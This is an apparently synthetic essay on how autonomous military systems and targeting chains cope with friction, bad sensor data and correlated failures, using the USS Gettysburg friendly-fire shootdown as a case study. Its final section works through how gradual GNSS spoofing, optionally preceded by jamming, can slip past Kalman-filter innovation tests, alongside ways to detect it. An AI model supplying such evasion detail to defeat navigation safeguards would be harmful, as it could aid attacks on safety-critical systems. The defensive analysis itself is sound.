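# How autonomous military systems handle bad data and friction in war

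## Friction, fog and the ways wartime data go wrong

Autonomous military systems are machines that, once someone activates them, carry out a task such as following a route, tracking an aircraft or attacking a target without further human input. Armed forces also use decision-support systems, programs that sort information and recommend actions for a person to approve. Both rely on data from cameras, radars, radio receivers and databases to describe their surroundings. In war, that description is often poor. Smoke may cover a target, a unit may move an hour after a drone photographs it, an enemy may transmit false signals, or an analyst may type the wrong coordinates. Soldiers wrote about such problems long before computers existed, and they still use the vocabulary of Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who died in 1831.

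### Clausewitz on friction and false reports

In *On War*, Clausewitz wrote that "everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He gave the example of a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of a day's journey by evening, four or five leagues on a good road. At the last station but one he finds no fresh horses, or bad ones. Then he meets hills, poor roads and a dark night, and is glad to reach miserable lodgings. An army suffers far more of these small mishaps because it consists of individuals, and the least important man in a battalion can delay the rest. Clausewitz called their accumulated effect friction, and he thought it was the only idea that broadly distinguishes real war from war on paper.

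Clausewitz first used the word "friction" in a letter to his future wife in September 1806, less than three weeks before France defeated Prussia at Jena and Auerstädt. According to Watts (2004) in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, he was complaining about the Prussian army, which had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff. By 1812 he had listed eight sources of friction, including insufficient knowledge of the enemy and uncertainty about one's own strength and position.

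Fog of war means uncertainty about what is happening, as distinct from friction, the mishaps that occur in carrying out a plan. When rain makes a column five hours late, the delay is friction, and the general's uncertainty about the column's location is fog. Clausewitz reckoned that three quarters of the things on which action in war depends lie in "clouds of great uncertainty", in the translation quoted in a War on the Rocks essay. He did not keep the two ideas strictly separate, since he counted the difficulty of seeing things correctly among the greatest sources of friction, and American officers often run them together as "fog and friction". The distinction is still useful for machines, because a better camera may reduce uncertainty without helping with a broken engine.

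In his chapter on information, Clausewitz warned that much of what a commander hears is contradictory, more of it is false, and most of it is doubtful. Contradictory reports at least prompt someone to look harder. An inexperienced officer is worse off when each new report confirms the last and adds detail, until he has to decide in haste and the reports all turn out to be lies, exaggerations and mistakes. Clausewitz blamed much of this on fear, which makes people magnify bad news. Fear doesn't affect software, but false reports that agree can still mislead it, for example if it counts ten reports that all repeat one frightened scout as ten separate pieces of evidence.

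American soldiers in the 1940s called the general confusion of war SNAFU, short for "situation normal, all fouled up" or a ruder version of the phrase. The Oxford English Dictionary entry, reproduced in Popik's *SNAFU (Situation Normal—All Fouled Up)*, gives the word a US military origin, with a first quotation from September 1941, and explains it as "the common soldier's laconic acceptance of the disorder of war".

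### The promise of networked sensors

In the 1990s some American officers and analysts expected technology to end much of this. Admiral William Owens argued that existing sensors, command systems and weapons, if properly connected, could detect, track and classify most militarily relevant objects in a cube of space about 200 nautical miles on a side. Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka made a related case for network-centric warfare in 1998. The Marine Corps Association's *Beans Bullets Band Aids...and Bytes* quotes a passage in which they attribute a force's strength to the links between its dispersed, well-informed parts.

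Watts disagreed, arguing that technology changes the form of friction but does not remove it. He had flown F-4 fighters over North Vietnam and later led a study within the US Air Force's survey of the 1991 Gulf War. He traced friction to three causes that no equipment can eliminate. People have physical and mental limits. The information that matters is scattered across the terrain, the organisation and the heads of individual people, so nobody ever has all of it. And combat is nonlinear, so a small error in understanding the situation can lead to a large difference in the outcome.

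Watts used the Gulf War as evidence, in which the American-led coalition had satellites, laser-guided bombs and stealth aircraft. On the third day, some F-111F crews aborted their sorties because they could not find their refuelling tankers. Targets also changed after take-off, and bomb damage assessments came late. Watts had experienced nearly all of these problems himself over Vietnam.

The same war also provides the best evidence for Owens's side. On the night of 30 January 1991, an airborne radar, JSTARS, detected at least two Iraqi brigades moving south through Kuwait, and coalition aircraft stopped both before they reached the Saudi border. Saddam Hussein had assumed that darkness would hide them. This is consistent with Watts's account, in which the difference in friction between the two sides decides combat, because the Iraqis had far more of it. But Watts also judged that the coalition's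 own friction was about as great as the Germans' during their conquest of France in 1940, which is much harder to establish because there is no agreed unit for measuring friction. His argument that the amount of friction has barely changed is therefore weaker than his strong argument that it cannot be eliminated.

Watts wrote about forces with people in them, but a machine that feels no fear and needs no sleep would escape only part of his first source of friction and neither of the other two. A drone has only the information that reaches its sensors and its radio, and a small error in its picture can still have a large effect. *Joint Vision 2020*, an American planning document that Watts cites with approval, lists the frailties of machines and information among the sources of friction. *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (Hughes, 2020) repeats one commentator's verdict that the networks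 of the 1990s had exchanged the fog of war for a "fog of systems". According to Gardner (2024), in *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, new sensors, networks and autonomy appear to reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and perhaps add new ones. Automation helps mostly when good information is combined with fairly predictable judgements, according to Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, and both tend to be lacking in a crisis or a battle.

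### From the sensor to the action

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention (Line of Defence, *Report identifies need for controls on autonomous weapons*, 2021). In practice, autonomy comes in degrees. In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) describe autonomy as a system's freedom in how it achieves its goals, and distinguish it from intelligence, the ability to work out the best way of achieving them. The same recognition software might draw a box on an operator's screen in one product and steer a missile in another.

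The important difference in handling bad data is whether a person or the system makes the final check. A person reading a recommendation may notice that the "command post" has a playground beside it, while an autonomous weapon relies on whatever final check its designers built in. But a person can help only with enough time and some information that did not come from the machine. Hughes argues that human approval may become a foregone conclusion against a swarm of drones or a hypersonic missile.

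*The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019) divides the general data chain into creation, collection, organisation and use. For targeting, a finer division into seven stages is more useful. For example, a drone is watching a road at night, and its sensor, a thermal camera, registers a warm shape. Software joins successive measurements into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. A network combines this track with reports from other aircraft and ground radars into a shared picture, a process called sensor fusion. A recognition model trained on example images classifies the object as a military truck, with a confidence of 0.9. The truck stops at a building, which an intelligence record in a database maintained by analysts lists as a depot. A program uses all this information to recommend an attack. The attack follows either because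 a person accepts the recommendation or because the weapon can attack without approval. The order varies in real systems, and recognition often takes place on board the drone before any data reach the network.

Small errors add up across the seven stages, as small difficulties do for Clausewitz's traveller. Suppose that each stage is right 98% of the time and that errors at different stages are independent. The whole chain is then right about 87% of the time (0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87). Independence is a simplification, because errors in war tend to cluster. Each stage also tends to pass on its result without the evidence behind it. In Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, UNIDIR researcher Arthur Holland Michel gave the example of a reconnaissance drone that, misled by false signals or bad data, rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians.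 The soldiers who act on that rating would not necessarily know of the fault, and in a fast-moving fight they might have no time to look for it.

### Seven faults in the data

Spazian and colleagues name four common data problems: incomplete data, low-quality data, incorrect or false data, and a mismatch between development data and deployment data. Data can be incorrect in several ways that need different remedies, and reports can also contradict each other, so a list of seven faults is more workable.

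Data are missing when information the system needs never arrives. According to Watts, low cloud over Baghdad on the second and third nights of the Gulf War caused F-117 stealth bombers to abort or fail in more than half of their planned strikes. Their laser-guided bombs needed a clear line of sight to the target, which the cloud blocked.

Noisy data contain random errors. If engine vibration shakes a drone's camera so that its bearing to a vehicle is off by a tenth of a degree, the estimated position at a range of 5 kilometres is off by about 9 metres, enough to put the vehicle on the wrong side of a street. Averaging helps because independent random errors partly cancel, so the mean of 100 readings has about a tenth of the typical error of a single reading. Averaging does not correct a constant error, such as the 9-metre shift in every reading from a camera mounted a tenth of a degree crooked.

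A stale record was once true and no longer is. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour may be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its position in a ten-minute-old report. Buildings change more slowly, so it is easier to overlook that a record of one is out of date. The age of a record is also at issue in the strike on the Iranian city of Minab. In the Gulf War, damage assessments arrived late, so a planner could send a second crew to a target already in ruins.

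Mislabelled data describe a real object accurately but give it the wrong name. Popular Science reports that in October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company demonstrated a targeting algorithm that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. During the demonstration, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

When data conflict, either some of the data or the interpretation of them must be wrong, but the conflict alone does not show which. Suppose a ship's radar shows an aircraft descending towards it as if to attack, but the aircraft answers an IFF query correctly (identification friend or foe, a coded radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically). Either the descent is not an attack or the identification is wrong.

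An opponent may deliberately feed false data to a machine. Popular Science describes a hypothetical autonomous scout that takes its location from a nearby mobile-phone tower, receives wrong information from the enemy and marks the wrong street as safe for soldiers. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as real, while jamming only drowns out the real ones. Physical objects can also mislead a machine. Researchers put a piece of tape on a 35-mile-an-hour speed sign and got a Tesla in self-driving mode to accelerate to 85.

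The seventh fault is a mismatch between the data and the model. A model may misread an accurate input because it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. In another of Popular Science's imagined cases, a camera system trained in the desert glare of White Sands Missile Range might misread the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning, even though the camera works properly.

Software can detect some of these faults without knowing the truth. Noise scatters the readings, contradictory sources disagree, and missing data often leave a gap, though an empty radar screen can mean either an empty sky or a radar that can't detect what is there. Software can also detect stale data if the record is dated and somebody has decided how old is too old. But a wrong label, a competent forgery or an unfamiliar scene can reach the next stage complete, sharp, recent and consistent with everything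 else. Clausewitz considered this worse than receiving contradictory reports, because nothing prompts anyone to check the information.

### Known unknowns

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), UNIDIR's fullest treatment of the subject, starts from the premise that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and consistent with the data used to develop and test it. War makes all four requirements harder to meet. Users therefore cannot always expect the system to perform as well as it did in tests. Some failures are certain to occur, but nobody can predict what form they will take, and Holland Michel calls these "known unknowns".

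Trials might show that a recognition model gets 2 images in 100 wrong, but that error rate can't be used to predict which scene will produce the next error, and it may not hold in another country or season. Popular Science contrasts errors found in testing with errors that testing missed. If testing shows that a targeting camera confuses trees with civilians, soldiers know to watch for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor detects a cluster of hot radiators, the software classifies them as people, and no test included radiators, the soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until after the shooting.

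In a press release from UNIDIR (2021), Holland Michel described autonomous systems as unique among complex weapons because their failure modes are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" is probably too strong, since armies have long failed in unforeseen ways. Still, a model that has learned from examples contains no list of rules that an engineer could check for the mistake. Adding safeguards is not enough either. Spazian and colleagues point out that testing cannot cover every problem a complex system may meet in a complex environment, and that backup measures can make the system more complicated or weaken the operator's oversight.

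They also point out that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for harm from a technical fault that nobody could have specifically anticipated. But everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself be a reason to anticipate harm, even if nobody can say when or how it will happen.

If designers cannot list the failures in advance, much depends on whether the system can detect bad information as it arises, at every stage between the sensor and the action. The system does not need to identify the cause. An impossible jump in a navigation unit's reported position is reason to distrust the signal, whether an enemy transmitter or a loose cable caused it.

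## Why errors in war arrive together

Designers usually guard against bad data by adding checks, so that the second catches what the first missed. Suppose a warship has three ways of recognising a friendly aircraft, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 cases. Now suppose a fifth of each check's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once, such as a power cut. Each check still fails 10% of the time, 2% because of the shared cause and 8% for reasons of its own. But all three now fail together with probability of about 0.02 + 0.08³ = 0.0205, or once in 49 cases, which is about twenty times as often. Anyone who tested the checks one at a time would see no difference.

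Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. Adding a fourth check of the same kind would cut the risk that every check fails to 0.01% if the failures were independent, but with the shared cause the risk stays at about 2%. With three checks, halving the shared part to a tenth of each check's failures lowers the risk to about 1.07% (0.01 + 0.09³).

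When checks share a cause of failure, a crew that knows one has failed should also trust the others less, whereas independent checks would be as reliable as before. With the shared cause, the crew should expect the next check to fail 26% of the time after one failure. After two failures, the third check fails 78% of the time, so the last check is least reliable when the crew has nothing else to rely on.

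Clustering makes the seven-stage chain from sensor to action more reliable, because a single error is enough to spoil the chain and further errors on the same occasion make no difference. If each stage is right 98% of the time, the chain is right about 87% of the time when errors are independent, but 98% of the time when they all fall on the same occasions. Clustering harms safeguards, however, because they are useful only if they fail at different times.

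In war, many errors share a cause. Haste weakens every check that needs a person's attention, since a crew with one minute to decide doesn't have time to query an aircraft again, look up the flight plan and telephone the carrier. Two displays that draw on the same radar will agree even when the radar is wrong. A single software fault can hold up messages from several sensors. The cloud that blocked the F-117s' lasers over Baghdad would also have hidden the targets from a drone's camera. An enemy can jam the radio links, send false navigation signals and launch a wave of drones in the same ten minutes. Because an enemy can choose the worst moment to cause these failures, the figure of one fifth in the example may be too low for a force under attack.

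### The USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 anti-aircraft missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets as they came in to land on the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the leading jet, whose two crew ejected and survived. The other missed the second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The cruiser's crew had mistaken both aircraft for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the area. The Navy released its internal command investigation, heavily redacted, on 4 December 2025.

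Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the strike group (the carrier and its escorts). It relied on IFF and two data networks to recognise friendly aircraft. Ships and aircraft use one network, Link 16, to exchange their positions and identities automatically by radio. The other, the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft. All three systems had known faults when the ship deployed, as the Indian Air Force officer Dhruv Shukla wrote in *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), an analysis of the redacted report. The watch officer's logbook showed an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the week before the shooting, where a healthy system would have had none. The IFF failed five more times in the last five hours, about twice that rate. Nobody reported those five failures to the strike group, whose standing orders required every ship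 to have a fully working IFF.

The IFF faults were intermittent. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes passages of the investigation in which sailors described old IFF returns on their displays, missing replies, and replies that did not match the tracks from CEC. An intermittent fault can be more dangerous than a complete failure, because operators have reason to trust a system that has worked well for hours. Link 16 also failed from about 18:00 to just after 21:00 GMT that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

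Gettysburg and the carrier had also hardly worked together. A shortage of refuelling ships on the US East Coast had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days, and the cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. It rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later the carrier launched its first strike on Houthi positions, and members of its air wing could not recall seeing anyone from the cruiser's air defence team at the rehearsal. According to Shukla, Gettysburg's crew had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the ranges at which fighters and ships would hand over targets to each other.

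The Houthis answered the strike sooner than expected, with drones and cruise missiles. The carrier reassigned some of its strike aircraft to defend the group, which surprised the captain of the cruiser Gettysburg so much that he called his superiors with concerns. Aircraft then returned on a schedule his crew did not know, and observers on the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

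As the last jets came back, several things went wrong within a short time. A new watch took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. Its operators did not know that the IFF had malfunctioned (The Washington Times, 2025). The ship's helicopter was landing, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar plane watching the same airspace, had trouble with its radar. The two Super Hornets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown".

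At 23:23 GMT the ship detected two incoming tracks, and within a minute or two the captain ordered the first missile fired in self-defence. The second followed about 40 seconds later. By then the leading jet had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the strike group's battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The group used command by negation, in which a subordinate acts unless a superior forbids it, and no superior intervened in time. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators also found that the admiral in command should have stopped the second shot.

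The investigators concluded that action at multiple levels could have prevented the shooting. The last column below is an inference from the published accounts about where a single working check would have been enough.

| Failure, in rough order | Kind | Known before that night? | Would a working check here have stopped the first missile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint exercise cut to two days | Training | Yes | Uncertain, since training acts through the other checks |
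| IFF fails repeatedly | Equipment | Yes on the cruiser, but not by the strike group | Very probably, because a coded reply would have marked the jets as friendly |
| Link 16 and CEC degraded | Equipment | Yes | Probably, if the jets were still sending their positions |
| Cruiser absent from the strike planning | Communication | Yes | Possibly, because the crew would have expected returning jets |
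| New watch unaware of the IFF fault | Communication | The fault was in the logbook | Possibly, because "unknown" would have meant less |
| Radar coverage reduced, Hawkeye radar faulty | Equipment | The landing was routine, the Hawkeye's fault less clear | Possibly, because an unbroken track is easier to identify |
| "Unknown" becomes "cruise missile" | Identification | No | Yes, if someone had asked the carrier which jets were landing |
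| No order to cease fire | Communication | No | Only if it came before launch, though it could have saved the second jet from attack |

Most of these failures were on record before the jets headed back, and many had shared causes. The cruiser's long absence from the group explains the thin training, the missing briefing and perhaps why people aboard the carrier didn't know about the IFF faults. The Houthi attack explains the reassigned aircraft, the unfamiliar return schedule and the haste. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when he signed off the investigation that he had failed to assess the strike group's total accumulated risk. Each deficiency may have looked tolerable to an officer who considered it in isolation.

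Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind, suggested another shared cause in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, an early 2025 article for Station HYPO. He wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources. By his account, one program in the ship's Aegis combat system delayed IFF replies, Link 16 position reports and electronic warfare messages. He says an operator had recognised the jet by its radar emissions but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. If Eyer is right, three checks that looked separate on the consoles all depended on the same faulty software. The investigation did find faults in the IFF and in Link 16 position reporting, but the passages TWZ quotes do not trace them to a single program.

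The press accounts disagree about how much the equipment mattered. The Aviationist says that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the malfunctions it lists, unless "mechanical" excludes software. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators blamed the captain most, and faulted people above and below him for relying too much on the ship's technology. They found that "multiple data points" had shown the jets to be friendly. Equipment faults and human error could both have contributed, because the faulty IFF removed the easiest way to identify the jets and left a tired or hurried crew to work it out from scattered data.

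Two problems coincided when a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, and an identification friend or foe (IFF) link had failed, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

### Are such accidents normal?

In the 1980s the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies make accidents of this kind unavoidable. He called them normal accidents because, however rare they are, they follow from how the system is built. They occur in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, many parts interact in ways that the operators can neither foresee nor easily observe. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack to stop it. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*,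 explains why no organisation can fully meet the demands of both properties. Tight coupling calls for central authority, because a small mishap can escalate before people have consulted one another, but complexity calls for local authority, because only the people on the spot understand what the system is doing.

The article's example is a false alarm in 1979, when American warning computers indicated a major Soviet nuclear attack. Someone had loaded data from a training tape just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed. Either event alone would have been easier to recognise.

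Some of the Gettysburg case fits this theory well. Landing a helicopter is unrelated to identifying aircraft, but it reduced radar coverage just as a jet was approaching. Command by negation is also meant to combine local and central authority, by letting local officers act unless a central one vetoes them. The veto failed because the people who held it took minutes to act and could not stop missiles that took seconds. Shukla argues that this arrangement suits a force with working equipment and a clear picture of the airspace, and that the known faults called for tighter procedures. The theory fits the IFF failures less well, because the crew had logged dozens of them in a week.

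The Navy's verdict that the accident was preventable is compatible with Perrow's argument, because each accident may be preventable even when the chance of avoiding them all is small. The Houthis had tried to engage US Navy forces more than 200 times by December 2024, according to Air Force Times. Suppose that during each of 200 attacks one friendly aircraft comes within range and the ship has the three checks from the opening example. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three fail in the same attack at least once during the campaign is about 18%. With the shared cause, it is about 98%. The error rates are invented, but the example shows how a risk that looks small in a single attack can become a near certainty over a long deployment.

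Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, applied Perrow's argument to autonomous weapons. He argues that an operator controls such a weapon only if they can predict its behaviour, including the conditions under which it will fail, and correct it when it does. Complexity makes the weapon's behaviour harder to predict, and its failures are harder to correct when it acts quickly. Scharre therefore measures the danger by a weapon's damage potential, which is the harm it could do from the time it starts to fail until a person can intervene. This harm depends on how dangerous the task is and how long it takes before a person can intervene.

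A weapon that waits for approval before each attack can do limited damage, since the operator may notice the error after one bad shot. One that needs no approval might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. In the Red Sea, the cruiser Gettysburg's two launches came about 40 seconds apart, and the order to cease fire took almost five minutes. At that pace, an automatic weapon with enough targets in view could have fired roughly eight missiles before the order came. Gettysburg also tracked a third friendly aircraft and did not fire at it. That is some evidence for Scharre's view of the human as a safeguard, although the published accounts do not establish why the crew held back.

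The same case shows the weakness of that safeguard, because the person who approved both shots relied on the same bad data as the ship's computers. A call to the carrier's approach controllers would have given him information from outside the ship's systems. Scharre accepts that people make mistakes too, and his claim is about how far an error spreads before it stops.

### The high-reliability reply

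Other researchers reject Perrow's pessimism. They study what they call high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with few serious accidents. Their standard examples include the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and submarines, which are as complex and tightly coupled as anything Perrow described. In *Machine Failing*'s summary of this research, such organisations defer to whoever knows most about a problem, regardless of rank, and work hard to learn from failures. They answer Perrow's dilemma by shifting authority between the centre and the front line as the situation requires. Some scholars have proposed these organisations as a model for managing autonomous weapons.

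The official findings on Gettysburg suggest that these habits were missing. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shooting to a lack of integrated training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for a subordinate speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake. The investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. An organisation that treated each IFF failure as a warning would have acted on the logbook days earlier.

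The reply relies on the record of nuclear-powered carriers, but the Truman is one of them, and its group lost three jets and collided with a merchant ship in less than five months. High reliability seems to depend on practice, spare people and time to talk, all of which war uses up. A shortage of tankers alone cut eight of the ten days of joint exercise, and a senior Navy official told reporters that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled. The reply gives good reason to think that organisations can lower the risk of clustered failures, but less reason to expect them to keep it low after months of combat, when they most need to.

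### Faults that begin in the contract

*Machine Failing* criticises both schools for starting too late. They examine what an armed force does with its software after delivery, when engineers and procurement officials have already made most of the important decisions. The article cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90% of the decisions relevant to safety were made at the concept stage.

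Military software has usually followed a waterfall model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the program, and the people who will use it try it near the end. The article identifies three ways this can lead to accidents. Users get confusing displays and controls because nobody watched them work with an early version. Developers miss hazards that arise only from the way crews operate the equipment. By the time testing reveals a problem, a redesign is too expensive. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

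The article's clearest example is the failure of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. A timing error in the software grew during long continuous operation until the battery could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. It failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Neither older theory explains this well, because the cause was not a mysterious interaction, and even a more careful crew could hardly have corrected for an error it did not know about.

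The article supports its case with three accidents, including the 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, and one success, the 2021 Kabul airlift, for which developers worked with users to revise their software in short cycles. These four selected cases can show that a mechanism operates, but not how often waterfall projects lead to accidents, because they include no safe systems built the same way. The article also concedes that even closely involved users cannot anticipate every situation. It adds an earlier cause to the other two theories without replacing either. Gettysburg's crew, for example, received faulty software and had too little practice with the ships around it, and an attack then exposed both problems.

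### One flaw in every copy

After the shooting, the Navy found that the software problem between IFF and other systems extended beyond Gettysburg. A Navy officer told reporters it was "across the board", according to TWZ. A second ship with the same fault would have been a poor check on the first. More than 30 US warships had taken part in these operations, and the Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

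Autonomous weapons can all make the same error at once, because every copy of a recognition model makes the same decision when it receives the same input. Suppose that a model wrongly finds a military truck in one scene out of 100, and that 100 drones view each scene. If every drone carried a different model with that error rate and the errors were independent, on average one drone would be wrong about each scene, and the other 99 could outvote it. If all the drones carry the same model and receive nearly the same image, all 100 are wrong about the same scene. Both fleets make the same number of errors on average, and a test report would show a 1% error rate for both, but comparing the drones' results would not reveal the error in the second fleet.

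Majority voting reduces errors less when models tend to fail together. If three independent models are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Three copies of one model with the same input are all wrong together 10% of the time, and their unanimous answer looks more convincing than it should. Real drones view a scene from different angles and distances, so their errors will usually fall between these extremes.

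Scharre calls the worst outcome "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side at once. He lists software errors, unexpected surroundings, hacking and deliberate manipulation by the enemy as possible triggers. The enemy's role matters most for how many weapons fail at once, because an opponent who finds a paint pattern that one drone misreads may be able to fool every drone of that type, and can save the trick for an attack. Human crews share errors too, especially if they had the same training, but they vary more, so a trick that fools one crew may not fool the next.

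Uniformity also has advantages. Thirty ships with the same software expose a rare fault about thirty times as fast as one ship does, and a single correction can repair them all. But until the fault is corrected, a commander whose drones all run the same model has to choose between grounding the whole fleet and sending all of it out with a flaw that the enemy may also have found. If he had two different types of drone, he could ground the faulty type and keep flying the other.

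## How a machine checks a sensor, and how false signals pass the check

A drone usually has several sensors for working out its position. A satellite receiver reports coordinates, accelerometers and gyroscopes measure movement, and a barometer indicates height. All of them are always slightly wrong, so the drone's software has to combine their readings and notice when one is badly wrong. The standard method is the Kalman filter, a calculation that the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Radar software uses the same calculation to track an aircraft from one sweep to the next.

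### Predict, measure, compare, correct

A Kalman filter repeats four steps, often many times a second. It predicts the current position from the previous estimate and the known motion. It then takes in a new measurement and subtracts the prediction from it to get a difference that engineers call the innovation. Finally, it moves the prediction part of the way towards the measurement.

Suppose a hovering drone's filter is estimating how far east the drone is of its launch point. The filter predicts 100 m, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 3 m. The satellite receiver measures 112 m, with a standard deviation of 4 m. Squaring the standard deviations gives the variances, 9 for the prediction and 16 for the measurement. The gain is the fraction of the gap between prediction and measurement that the filter corrects, here 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36. The new estimate is 100 + 0.36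 × 12 = 104.3 m, and its standard deviation is 2.4 m, smaller than that of either source. With a better receiver, accurate to 1 m, the gain would be 0.9 and the estimate would move most of the way to 112 m.

If gusts then move the drone in a random walk, with a typical step of 1.8 m between measurements, the uncertainty rises from 2.4 m back to 3 m, because the variances add (5.76 + 3.24 = 9). The cycle repeats with the same gain of 0.36.

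### When a gap is too large

Whether a gap of 12 m is suspicious depends on how large the gaps usually are. If the errors in the prediction and the measurement are random and independent, the gap has a variance of 9 + 16 = 25. The innovation test divides the square of the gap by this variance, which gives 144/25 = 5.76. When the sensors are healthy, these scores follow a chi-square distribution, so 5% of them exceed 3.84 and 1% exceed 6.63. The 12 m gap therefore fails the test at the 95% threshold but passes at the 99% threshold.

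The same reading can count as an error or as ordinary noise, depending on the threshold an engineer chose in advance. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) notes that the threshold and the expected rate of false alarms determine each other exactly. A receiver that reports ten times a second would set off a false alarm about every two seconds at the 95% threshold and every ten seconds at the 99% threshold. Few operators would tolerate either rate. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger errors through, with gaps of up to 12.9 m passing at 99%, compared with 9.8 m at 95%.

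A pass is weak evidence that the sensor is right. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) interprets a pass as meaning only that there is not enough evidence to believe in an attack. An alarm does not prove an attack either. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), a survey of ways to detect false satellite signals on phones, describes a method that compares positions calculated from satellite signals with data from a phone's motion sensors. The gaps between the two grew during spoofing, but also when signals were weak or bounced off buildings.

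*Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) points out that the test also accepts larger gaps when the filter is uncertain. In the hovering example, suppose the software rejects every reading that fails at 95%. Each rejection leaves the prediction uncorrected while the gusts add another 3.24 to its variance. After four rejections, a false reading that is still 12 m from the prediction scores 3.79 and passes. Jamming has a similar effect. If it blocks the satellite signal for 100 steps, the largest gap that passes grows from 9.8 m to about 37 m, so an attacker who jams the receiver first can then use false readings that are further from the prediction.

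### A drift slow enough to pass

A spoofer who suddenly moves the reported position by 100 m produces a score of 10,000/25 = 400, which fails any reasonable test. A patient spoofer moves it by 1 m a step. On the first step the gap is 1 m, and the filter corrects 36% of it, leaving 0.64 m. On the second step the false position moves another metre, so the gap is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64 m. The gap grows until the correction at each step equals the 1 m drift, which happens at a gap of 1/0.36, or about 2.8 m. The score is then 2.8²/25, or about 0.3.

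Noise still causes occasional alarms. At the 99% threshold, about 1 reading in 100 fails the check without an attack and about 2 in 100 fail with one, a difference nobody would notice at the time. After 100 steps, the filter's estimate is 98 m off, but its calculated standard deviation is still 2.4 m.

With healthy sensors the gaps scatter evenly around zero, but in the attack they lean to one side, and averaging makes this easier to detect. A single gap has a standard deviation of 5 m, but the average of 100 gaps has one of only 0.5 m (its standard error), so a steady lean of 2.8 m puts the average about 5.6 standard errors from zero. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (2020) proposes a related remedy that uses only the signs of the gaps. In this example, about 71 of 100 gaps would be positive, compared with about 50 for a healthy sensor.

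| False drift per step | Settled gap | Score from the drift alone | Error after 100 steps | Average of 100 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 13.9 m | 7.7 | 491 m, if the filter accepts every reading | 28 standard errors from zero |
| 1 m | 2.8 m | 0.3 | 98 m | 5.6 standard errors |
| 0.1 m | 0.28 m | 0.003 | 9.8 m | 0.56 standard errors |

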